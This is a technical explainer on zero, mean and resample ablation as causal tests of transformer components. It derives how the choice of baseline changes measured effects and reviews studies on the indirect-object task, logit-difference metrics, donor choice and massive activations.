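# Zero, mean and resample ablation as causal tests of neural network components

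## What an ablation experiment measures

An ablation experiment is a causal test of one part of a neural network. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces the part's output with some other value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and compares the result with that of an ordinary run. If the result hardly changes, the part did little for that input. The experimenter has to choose the replacement value, called the baseline, such as a vector of zeros or the part's average output.

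The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse the conclusion about whether a component drives a behavior. An independent researcher tried both on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to find which part of the model drove a particular feature. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network the researcher had trained to re-express the model's internal states as combinations of many learned features, and it became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Replacing the output of a single attention head, L12H3 (layer 12, head 3), with zeros cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggests that the head drives the feature. Replacing it with the head's average output raised the activity by 7%, which suggests that it does not. This is one informal observation about one layer of one model, with effect sizes from a single run, so it shows that a reversal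 can happen but not how often.

Zero and mean ablation agree closely in some models but less closely in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes the 1% of units most tied to a grammatical phenomenon and compares the accuracy lost by replacing their outputs with zeros to the accuracy lost by replacing them with an average. The two sets of losses correlated at 0.988 or higher in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The results differ because zeroing removes a part's constant output as well as its variation across inputs, while averaging removes only the variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes out this decomposition for attention heads.

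### Components and the residual stream

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is the standard test model in this literature, the vector has 768 entries. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms each position's vector separately.

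Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Standard code joins the outputs of a layer's heads together and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this gives exactly the same result as letting each head work alone and adding up what the heads produce. So the vector that leaves the last layer is a plain sum:

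$$r_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} m$$

Here $e$ is the initial encoding, and every $h$ and $m$ is a vector of the same length. A final matrix turns $r_{\text{final}}$ into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer and again before the final matrix, so although the terms add up exactly in the stream, their contributions to the logits add up only approximately.

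Ablation is well defined because a component's output is one term in the sum that forms the residual stream, and the experimenter can replace that term with another vector without changing the weights. Every later head and MLP block takes the altered stream as input and may produce a different output. The measured effect of ablating a head in layer 2 therefore includes both the change in its direct contribution to the final sum and the resulting changes in later components' outputs.

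Experimenters can ablate components of different sizes. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) describes an MLP block as a collection of neurons, each of which multiplies its own fixed vector by a single number, its activation. Ablating a neuron then means overwriting that number. A learned feature or direction is a part of the activation vector that spans several neurons. Experimenters can also ablate a head at every token position or only at some.

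### The intervention and the ablation loss gap

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, supply a compact notation. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the input and $A$ the component, with $A(x)$ its normal output on that input. Then $M_A(x, a)$ is what the model produces on $x$ when the experimenter sets $A$ to the value $a$ and computes everything else as usual. Putting in $a = A(x)$ gives back the intact model. The three common baselines are three choices of $a$:

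- Zero ablation sets $a$ to a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation sets $a$ to the average of $A(x')$ over a chosen set of inputs $x'$, the reference distribution.
- Resample ablation sets $a$ to $A(x')$ for a single input $x'$, the donor, drawn from a reference distribution.

To turn the comparison into a number, let $P$ be the model's average loss over the inputs of some task, where a higher loss means a worse performance. The ablation loss gap is the loss of the ablated model minus that of the intact one:

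$$\Delta = P(M_{\text{ablated}}) - P(M)$$

Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact model's own predictions, while other experimenters score it against the correct answers. When the comparison is with the intact model's predictions and uses a measure such as KL divergence (below), the gap is never negative, since any change counts as damage. The gap can be negative when the model is scored against correct answers, because some components push it towards the wrong answer and it does better without them. Either way, $\Delta$ is an average over inputs, so a head that has a large effect on one prompt in fifty and none on the rest will have a small gap.

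### The indirect object task

Most comparisons of baselines use one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a behaviour simple enough to trace through GPT-2 small from input to output. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the correct continuation is "Mary". One way to solve the task is to collect the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

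Each prompt also has a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar is unchanged and a name is still a sensible continuation, but no name repeats, so nothing in the sentence singles out one of the first two as the answer. Experimenters use these prompts as a reference distribution. A head's output on them, either averaged or taken from one donor prompt, contains information common to all such sentences but not the information needed for IOI.

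How well GPT-2 small does the task depends on the measure. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%. The most likely reason for the difference is that ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking "Mary" above every other token in the vocabulary; Wang and colleagues put the average probability of the right name at only 49%. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and a result about its heads may not carry over to a larger model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this task and five others on newer models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

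### Logit difference and KL divergence

The logit difference, one of two measures that account for most of the published numbers, is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a stated wrong one. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 14.0 and "John" 10.5. The difference of 3.5 corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 ($e^{3.5}$) in favour of "Mary". If the logits after an ablation are 12.0 and 11.0, the difference falls to 1.0 and the odds to less than 3 to 1. The ablation has removed most of the model's preference, but "Mary" is still ahead, so a count of how often the right name beats the wrong one would not change. On the real version of this task, the intact GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56.

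KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. With $p$ for the intact model's probabilities and $q$ for the ablated model's, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

summed over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose only three continuations are possible, "Mary", "John" and "the", and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. An ablation changes these to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The three terms of the sum are 0.416, 0.069 and −0.232, for a divergence of about 0.25. The logit difference has not moved at all, because "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" both before and after.

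We would expect that pattern from ablating a component that signals that some name comes next. Whether this effect should count depends on the question. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to this kind of experiment, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the logit difference when measures disagree, in part because it cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally. The logit difference is also close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds a fixed amount to the preference for "Mary" has the same measured effect whatever the other components do. This is not true of probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

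The logit difference also has a flaw, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe too. It rises equally whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. If a model already favours the wrong name, damage that flattens all its preferences will look like an improvement. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises any departure from the intact model's output, but for the same reason it picks up many changes unrelated to the task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, and found that plain probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

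### Needed and enough

Replacing one component and leaving the others alone tests whether that component is needed. The opposite experiment keeps a chosen set of components and replaces everything else, which tests whether the set is enough.

The second design is how researchers check a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the intact model's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, express it for IOI as the percentage of the logit difference recovered:

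$$\frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the intact model}} \times 100$$

A score of 100 means the circuit's output favors the right name as strongly as the whole model's does. The score can exceed 100 if the circuit's output favors that name more strongly, and it can fall below zero.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. If each head is counted separately at each token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the model's heads. They mean-ablated the rest, using averages from the three-name prompts. The circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the intact model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. They left the MLP blocks running, so the result shows that these heads are enough given working MLP blocks. The test also made nearly all of the attention terms in the sum artificial, whereas ablating a single head makes only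 one term artificial.

Ablating a component tests whether the model needs it, while keeping only that component tests whether it is enough alone. Neither test can replace the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. If a model needs both $A$ and $B$ to give the right answer (an AND gate), ablating either one breaks the behaviour, but keeping only $A$ does not preserve it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), ablating $A$ changes nothing because $B$ is still there, and an experimenter who ablates the components one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Transformers contain both arrangements, since a later head may depend on an earlier one and some heads have backups.

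Oskin measured necessity and sufficiency separately, on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and with attention heads divided into single channels. For a typical prediction, removing a particular set of thirteen components changes the answer, while removing thirteen random ones does not. Eight components are enough to produce the same token when Oskin zeroes every other neuron and attention channel at that position. Eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions. This sufficiency is conditional on the other token positions, which keep their normal activity. The standard is also looser than the one Wang and colleagues used, since the model only has to output the same token and may do so with much less confidence.

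Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so random sets matter as a control. To test whether a task's circuit is needed, Li and Subramani zero-ablate it, then zero-ablate a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks, and divide the difference in accuracy by the intact model's accuracy. By this test, the circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were needed for most of their tasks. They also compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating another task's. With circuits from one discovery method, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more; with a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. Those circuits consisted mostly of MLP blocks that the tasks shared. Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

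## The arithmetic of the three baselines

One function describes all three baselines. Fix the component at the same value $a$ on every input, run the model over the whole task, and average the loss measured against the intact model's own output:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $L$ is any loss that is zero when the two outputs agree, such as KL divergence or squared error. Li and Janson introduce this function inside a short proof, and the ablation loss gap for each baseline follows from it:

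- Zero ablation gives $g(0)$.
- Mean ablation gives $g(m)$, where $m$ is the component's average output.
- Resample ablation gives the average of $g(A(x'))$ over donors $x'$, that is, the average of $g$ over the values the component itself takes.

The third result holds only if the experimenter draws the donor independently of the input. Every input is then paired with the donor values in the same proportions, so one can average over inputs first, which gives $g$, and then over donor values. Choosing a donor that shares most of its words with the input violates this condition, because some combinations of input and donor value never occur.

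The intact model uses a different value of $a$ for each input, while each point on the curve $g$ uses a single value for all inputs. The intact model is therefore not a point on the curve, and even the lowest point of $g$ (the baseline for optimal ablation) can be well above zero. The derivations below assume that the reference distribution is the task's own inputs.

### The linear case

Suppose the component outputs a single number $A(x)$, and the model's output is $wA(x) + r(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed weight and $r(x)$ is everything the other components contribute. Replacing $A(x)$ with $a$ changes the output by $w(a - A(x))$, since $r(x)$ cancels. With squared error as the loss,

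$$g(a) = w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a - A)^2\big] = w^2\big[(a-m)^2 + v\big]$$

where $m$ is the mean of the component's output and $v$ its variance. This is a parabola whose lowest point is at $a = m$. Putting in $a = 0$ gives a gap of $w^2(m^2+v)$ for zero ablation, and $a = m$ gives $w^2v$ for mean ablation. For resample ablation, the average of $(a-m)^2$ over the component's own values is $v$, so the gap is $w^2(v+v) = 2w^2v$.

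Three constructed components, all with $w = 1$, show how far apart the results can be:

| Mean $m$ | Variance $v$ | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The component with $m=3$ and $v=0$ outputs the same number for every input, so it gives later layers no information about the input. Zeroing it still increases the loss by 9, because the rest of the model depends on that constant. When the mean is zero, zero and mean ablation are the same operation.

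Resample ablation produces twice the error of mean ablation. Mean ablation's error comes only from the input's distance from the average, which contributes $v$. Resampling adds a second $v$ because the random donor is also some distance from the average. The doubled error does not mean that the component matters twice as much.

Mean and resample ablation always rank linear components in the same order, because the factor of two is the same for every component. Zero ablation can reverse that order. Suppose one component has $m = 3$ and $v = 1$, and another has $m = 0$ and $v = 4$. Zero ablation gives gaps of 10 and 4, so the first component looks more important. Mean ablation gives 1 and 4, and resample ablation gives 2 and 8, so the second looks more important under both. Zeroing a component does more damage than resampling it exactly when $m^2$ exceeds $v$.

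A real component outputs a vector, so $w$ is a vector too. The formulas still hold if $m$ and $v$ stand for the mean and variance of $w \cdot A(x)$. Zero ablation of a head with a large average output can therefore have no effect, if that average points in a direction that doesn't affect the later layers.

Statisticians had already derived the factor of two for a different purpose. To measure how much a predictive model relies on an input variable, they often shuffle that variable's values among the examples and record how much the error rises. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that when the best prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, the rise in squared error is exactly twice the variance of the shuffled variable's contribution. They measured error against the true outcome, whereas this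 section measures the gap from the intact model's output, but the result is the same because the noise in the outcome cancels.

In a fixed linear model, the correlation between two components does not affect the gap for either one, because $r(x)$ cancels. It does affect the weights that a good model has. Gregorutti and colleagues showed that when two variables predict the outcome equally well and have correlation $c$, each variable's weight is proportional to $1/(1+c)$. As $c$ approaches 1, the importance of each falls toward a quarter of its value at $c = 0$, although the information they share remains just as useful.

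### How far real components follow the linear case

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested linearity directly. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values on a scale where +1 is the neuron's value on the original statement, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between. For units in later layers, they fitted a straight line to the unit's contribution to the verdict at +1, 0 and −1, and used it to predict the contribution at +½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1 the response levelled off. So a straight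 line approximates the response fairly well between the neuron's values on the two statements, but poorly some way outside them.

Any baseline has a place on this scale. If the neuron's value is $a_{\text{own}}$ on the statement and $a_{\text{partner}}$ on its partner, a replacement value $a$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{a_{\text{own}} + a_{\text{partner}} - 2a}{a_{\text{partner}} - a_{\text{own}}}$$

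A hypothetical neuron outputs 5 on every true statement and 1 on every false one. Its mean over a balanced set is 3, which is a dose of 0 for both kinds of statement. A random donor is equally likely to supply 5 or 1, so resampling either leaves the output unchanged or swaps it for the other value. The squared change is 0 or 16, for an average of 8, twice the 4 that mean ablation gives. For a true statement, zero is a dose of −1.5, further from the normal output of 5 than the false-statement output of 1 is. For a false statement, zero is a dose of +1.5, so zeroing exaggerates the neuron's "false" signal instead of removing it.

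Real neurons vary within each class, which makes the doses less regular. Ahmad and colleagues found that the variance of the resampling dose was between 1.35 and 2.48, compared with 1 for a pure coin flip. Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 over a balanced set, but its dose reached 5.1 on individual pairs whose two values were close together.

Other measurements break the linear formulas. If a fixed weight connects the component to the output, the resampling gap divided by the zero gap is $2v/(m^2+v)$, which cannot exceed 2. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared the two gaps for every attention layer and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the squared change in the logit difference. For the first MLP block, on prompts that ask for a fact, swapping in a donor's output did 2.31 times as much damage as zeroing. Each donor came from the ten prompts most similar to the input in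 logit difference and in the size of each layer's contribution. Similar donors would usually make a swap less damaging, so the true excess over the linear limit may be larger. Later layers probably process this block's output in a way no fixed weight can describe. When Guo and colleagues held the late layers at their normal outputs during the swap, 82% of its effect disappeared, so most of the effect depended on how those layers processed the altered signal.

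The linear formulas also imply that zeroing can never do less damage than substituting the mean, since $m$ is the lowest point of the parabola. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reported the opposite for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. As more and more feature maps were ablated, zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean. The mean is also the best constant for a whole group of linear components, so ablating many at once does not explain this result. Either the later layers were far from linear, or the measure of damage behaved very differently from squared error.

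### When later layers are curved

For a curved model, a second-order expansion of $g$ around the mean shows which way resampling and averaging will differ. For a value $a$ near $m$,

$$g(a) \approx g(m) + g'(m)(a-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}g''(m)(a-m)^2$$

Averaging this over the donor's values removes the middle term, because the donor's deviations from the mean cancel, and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(A(x'))\big] \approx g(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(m)\,v$$

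Resampling therefore gives a larger gap than mean ablation when $g$ curves upwards at the mean, and a smaller one when it curves downwards. The difference grows with the variance. In the linear case, $g'' = 2w^2$, which recovers the extra $w^2v$ exactly.

For KL divergence, $g$ curves upwards everywhere if the logits are a linear function of the component's output, and resampling then never gives a smaller gap than averaging. Real transformers have MLP blocks and normalisation steps between the component and the logits, so this isn't guaranteed. The curvature is often too large to ignore. Attribution patching saves compute by estimating the effect of replacing a component from the slope at its normal value, without running the altered model. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) starts from the problem that these estimates can be badly wrong, because a straight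 line misses the curvature over a full-sized replacement.

An exact condition is available when later layers apply some function $f$ to the component's output and add the result to everything else. With squared error, the gaps are

$$\text{mean: } \operatorname{Var} f(A) + \big(f(m) - \mathbb{E}f(A)\big)^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\operatorname{Var} f(A)$$

The second expression generalizes the result that Gregorutti and colleagues proved. Mean ablation has an extra penalty because $f$ of the average generally differs from the average of $f$. If that penalty exceeds the variance of $f(A)$, mean ablation does more damage than resample ablation.

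### A value whose sign is never used

In an extreme constructed example, a component outputs +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and later layers use only the square of this output. The square is always 1, so later layers get no information about the input from this component.

Zero ablation changes the square from 1 to 0 on every input, so the gap is 1. Mean ablation gives the same gap because the component's mean is also 0. Resampling replaces the component's value with +1 or −1, so the square stays 1 and the gap is 0. Here $g(a) = (a^2-1)^2$, which has a second derivative of −4 at the mean, so the second-order expansion predicts a resampling gap of $1 - 2 = -1$. The expansion correctly predicts that resampling gives a smaller gap than mean ablation, but a gap measured against the intact model's output cannot be negative. The prediction fails because the approximation is accurate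 only near the mean, and values of ±1 are too far from it.

Whether the effect measured by zero and mean ablation is misleading depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Later layers need a number of magnitude 1, and the gap of 1 correctly measures the effect of not supplying it. But an experimenter would be wrong to conclude from this gap that the model gets information about the input from the component.

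The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations of a network by resampling, also objects that the mean need not be close to any value the component actually takes. It gives the example of a model that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on inputs where the model already guesses too high, because it increases the error, and harmful on inputs where the model guesses too low, because it reduces the error.

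### Two components that cancel

Ablating several components at once raises a question that does not come up with one: should they all take their values from the same donor? Suppose, again as a constructed example, that component $A$ outputs a number $s$ that varies between inputs, component $B$ always outputs $-s$, and later layers add the two. Their sum is always zero. With $m$ and $v$ as the mean and variance of $s$, the squared-error gaps are:

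| Baseline | $A$ alone | $A$ and $B$ together |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $m^2+v$ | 0 |
| Mean | $v$ | 0 |
| Resample, shared donor | $2v$ | 0 |
| Resample, separate donors | $2v$ | $2v$ |

With a shared donor, $A$ outputs $s'$ and $B$ outputs $-s'$, so the sum is still zero. With separate donors, the two values come from different prompts and no longer cancel. The gap of $2v$ comes entirely from breaking the correlation between the components, since together they contribute nothing to the output.

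Using separate donors instead of a shared one can make the gap larger or smaller. For two components that later layers add together, the switch changes the gap by $-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B)$, so the gap grows when the components work against each other and shrinks when they duplicate each other. If both components output $s$, a shared donor gives a gap of $8v$ and separate donors give $6v$, because two unrelated errors partly offset each other. The choice makes no difference if the components vary independently. Every pair of components in the ablated set adds its own covariance term, so the total change can become large in a circuit test that replaces a hundred heads at once.

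*Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate donors as tests of different hypotheses. The claim that a set of components together does not matter permits only replacements that take all the values from one prompt. Separate donors test the more specific claim that no combination of these values matters, even if the values never occur together. By default, the method uses one donor for all the unimportant inputs to the same part of the network and different donors for different parts.

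The authors have two reasons for not giving every component its own donor. They think later layers need to receive inputs with some of their usual correlations, though they are unsure which ones. They also point out that the result would depend on how the experimenter divides up the model. One can rewrite any network as an equivalent one with different parts, for instance by splitting a component that always outputs zero into two that output $s$ and $-s$. With separate donors, these outputs would generally no longer cancel, so the ablation would show an effect even though the original component did nothing.

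### Changes that average to zero

The change in logit difference can be positive or negative, unlike squared error or KL divergence, and experimenters often average it over prompts without taking absolute values. Suppose a component adds its output directly to the logit difference and outputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 on four constructed prompts. The mean output is 3, and each prompt's donor for resample ablation is one of the other three prompts.

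| Normal value | Change under zero | Change under mean | Donor's value | Change under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +1 | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| Average | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

All three ablations change the logit difference on every prompt, but the average change under mean and resample ablation is zero. It would be zero for any set of values, however widely they varied. The average change under zero ablation is −3, which is the component's mean with its sign reversed and also doesn't reflect the variation. Squaring the changes before averaging gives 11.5 for zero ablation, 2.5 for mean ablation and 5.5 for resample ablation, so the effect is visible under every baseline.

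Signed averages still work on the indirect object task, because the connection between a head's output and the logit difference is not fixed there. The right answer is "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, so the same output can raise the logit difference on the first prompt and lower it on the second. If $s(x)$ is the slope of the measure with respect to the component on input $x$, the average effect of the component, to first order, is

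$$\mathbb{E}[s\,A] = \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[A] + \operatorname{Cov}(s, A)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation over the same inputs removes only the covariance, which is large for a head that writes whichever name is correct, "Mary" or "John".

The covariance is often large in practice. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) estimates both terms for learned features. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger than the mean-activation term in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, 34% for Gemma-2-2B, 39% for Gemma-2-9B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. Including the covariance reversed the sign of the predicted effect in 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of cases respectively. The Llama figures are based on only 23 estimates. When the sign reverses, an experimenter who only multiplies a feature's average activity by its average influence would get the direction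 of the effect wrong.

A simple way to stop positive and negative changes from cancelling is to average their absolute values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) does this with its estimates for each pair of prompts.

Cancellation can also occur with an ordinary loss if the experimenter scores the model against the correct answers. *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* constructs a model that should add up a list of digits but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last entry in the list is either +1 or −1. Resampling it leaves the entry unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases a −1 replaces a +1 and the error falls to 0, and in the remaining quarter a +1 replaces a −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the last entry appears not to matter. Comparing the resampled outputs with the intact model's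 outputs instead gives an average squared error of 2, which shows that the entry does matter. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual samples.

*Causal scrubbing* defends comparing averages on the grounds that part of what a network does may be noise, and a test that penalises every changed output would require an explanation of the noise as well. On this view, a component that helps on some inputs and hurts equally on others is not part of the explanation of why a model scores well on average. An experimenter who wants to know whether the component affects the output at all still needs a measure in which opposite changes cannot cancel.

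## When zero is a neutral value and when it is not

Zero ablation needs no data, whereas mean ablation requires choosing a reference distribution and running the model over it, and resample ablation requires activations from other inputs. Zero ablation also has a simple effect on the residual stream. It removes the component's term from the sum, so later layers receive what they would receive in a network without that component. Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller want to know how a model behaves without the parts they delete.

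Zeroing a component removes the constant part of its output as well as the part that varies, so the gap in performance measures how much a reconstruction from scratch would have to recover. A researcher who claims to explain a head completely has to account for the constant, but mean ablation would supply it without the researcher having to explain it.

Zero ablation removes no more information about the input than mean or resample ablation. Li and Janson call an ablation "total" when the replacement value is independent of the input, and all three methods meet that definition. Whether zero is a good replacement value therefore depends on how it affects the rest of the network.

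### Constant outputs that act as biases

Many neural network layers add a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. A component whose output barely varies also acts as a bias, and training adjusts the weights of later layers with that output present. Zeroing the component shifts the input to those layers, and this shift produces the $m^2$ term in the linear formula.

The shift can distort a ranking of components. On the indirect object task, Li and Janson ranked the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by their gap under several baselines. They compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, where the donor is the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

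Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found nearly constant activations so large that setting a handful of them to zero destroys the model's performance. They call an entry of the residual stream a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B (2023), at most four of about 40,000 entries qualify when the input is a short sentence. They lie in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. For an activation with that mean and standard deviation, the linear formula gives a gap under zero ablation about 330 times the gap under mean ablation.

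Sun and colleagues overwrote these entries once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Zeroing the entries raised it from 5.47 to a value recorded as infinite and lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%. With the entries set to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, zeroing raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, and averaging again left it unchanged. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did not hurt performance.

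The constant reaches other tokens through attention. A head scores each token it can see, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations get slightly positive scores while most others get negative ones, so they take most of the attention. Such tokens are called attention sinks. Heads copy nearly the same vector from the sink to every position, so it works as a bias. Sun and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit bias in each head, which performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

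Later work found that the damage from zeroing varies widely between models. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a broader set. Some of their perplexities on the Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
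| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is in the tens of thousands for Mistral-7B. With the entries zeroed, Mistral-7B had a far higher perplexity of 26 million, so the ablation had made it confidently predict wrong tokens. By contrast, zeroing changed the perplexity of GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B by no more than 0.15 on any of three test sets.

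Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm. They noticed a weak tendency for it to do more harm where the massive activations appear abruptly in the first few layers and then stay constant. In Falcon-2-11B, where the activations build up in steps, zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. One possible reason is that later layers in such models restore the zeroed activations.

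An experiment in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) fits this explanation. Li held three massive dimensions at either zero or the layer's median after every layer instead of once, so later layers could not restore them. Loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2 small, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B. Holding three random dimensions raised it by at most 0.18. However, Li also overwrote the massive dimensions at every token, so the larger effect in GPT-2 may have a different cause. Li tested eight sequences and did not report results for zero and the median separately. The two values are probably almost equally wrong for the first token, since a median over all tokens reflects the ordinary ones.

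Losing the attention sink does not explain all of this damage. In Llama-3-8B the share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, but in GPT-2 and Pythia it did not fall at all. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing the sink completely made performance worse but weakening it moderately made performance better, so the sink's normal strength is not always the best one.

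Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, observed massive activations outside transformers, in a residual MLP and in ResNet18, an image network. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones gave 63.7%. The researchers did not test replacing the activations with their mean, so their results do not separate the effect of losing a constant from the effect of losing information.

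### Why some studies leave the first token alone

In a model that reads from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself. Many models also start every prompt with the same special token, usually called BOS (beginning of sequence). In those models, each component's output at the first position is identical on every prompt, so mean and resample ablation change nothing there if the experimenter takes the replacement from the same position. Zero ablation can still do great damage, even though the output it removes carries no information about the prompt.

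Zeroing an early MLP block can cause this damage by accident. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the output of the first layer's MLP block in LLaMA3 8B at the BOS token alone prevented an attention sink from forming in any later layer. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) similarly traces GPT-2's massive activations to the first MLP block, which produces them from the encoding of position 1. An experimenter who zeroes that block at every position during a task about names may therefore measure the loss of the sink along with any effect on how the model handles names.

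For this reason, some experimenters exclude the first position from ablation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* zeroes each learned feature at every position except the first, which it treats as a fixed part of the later computation.

The first position also distorts averages. Suppose a dimension holds 2,557 at the first token and about 0 at the other 99 tokens of a prompt. Its average over positions is about 26. Replacing the first token's value with 26 changes it almost as much as replacing it with zero, and putting 26 at the other 99 tokens adds a signal they never normally have. Owen and colleagues avoided this by computing one average for first tokens and another for massive activations at later tokens.

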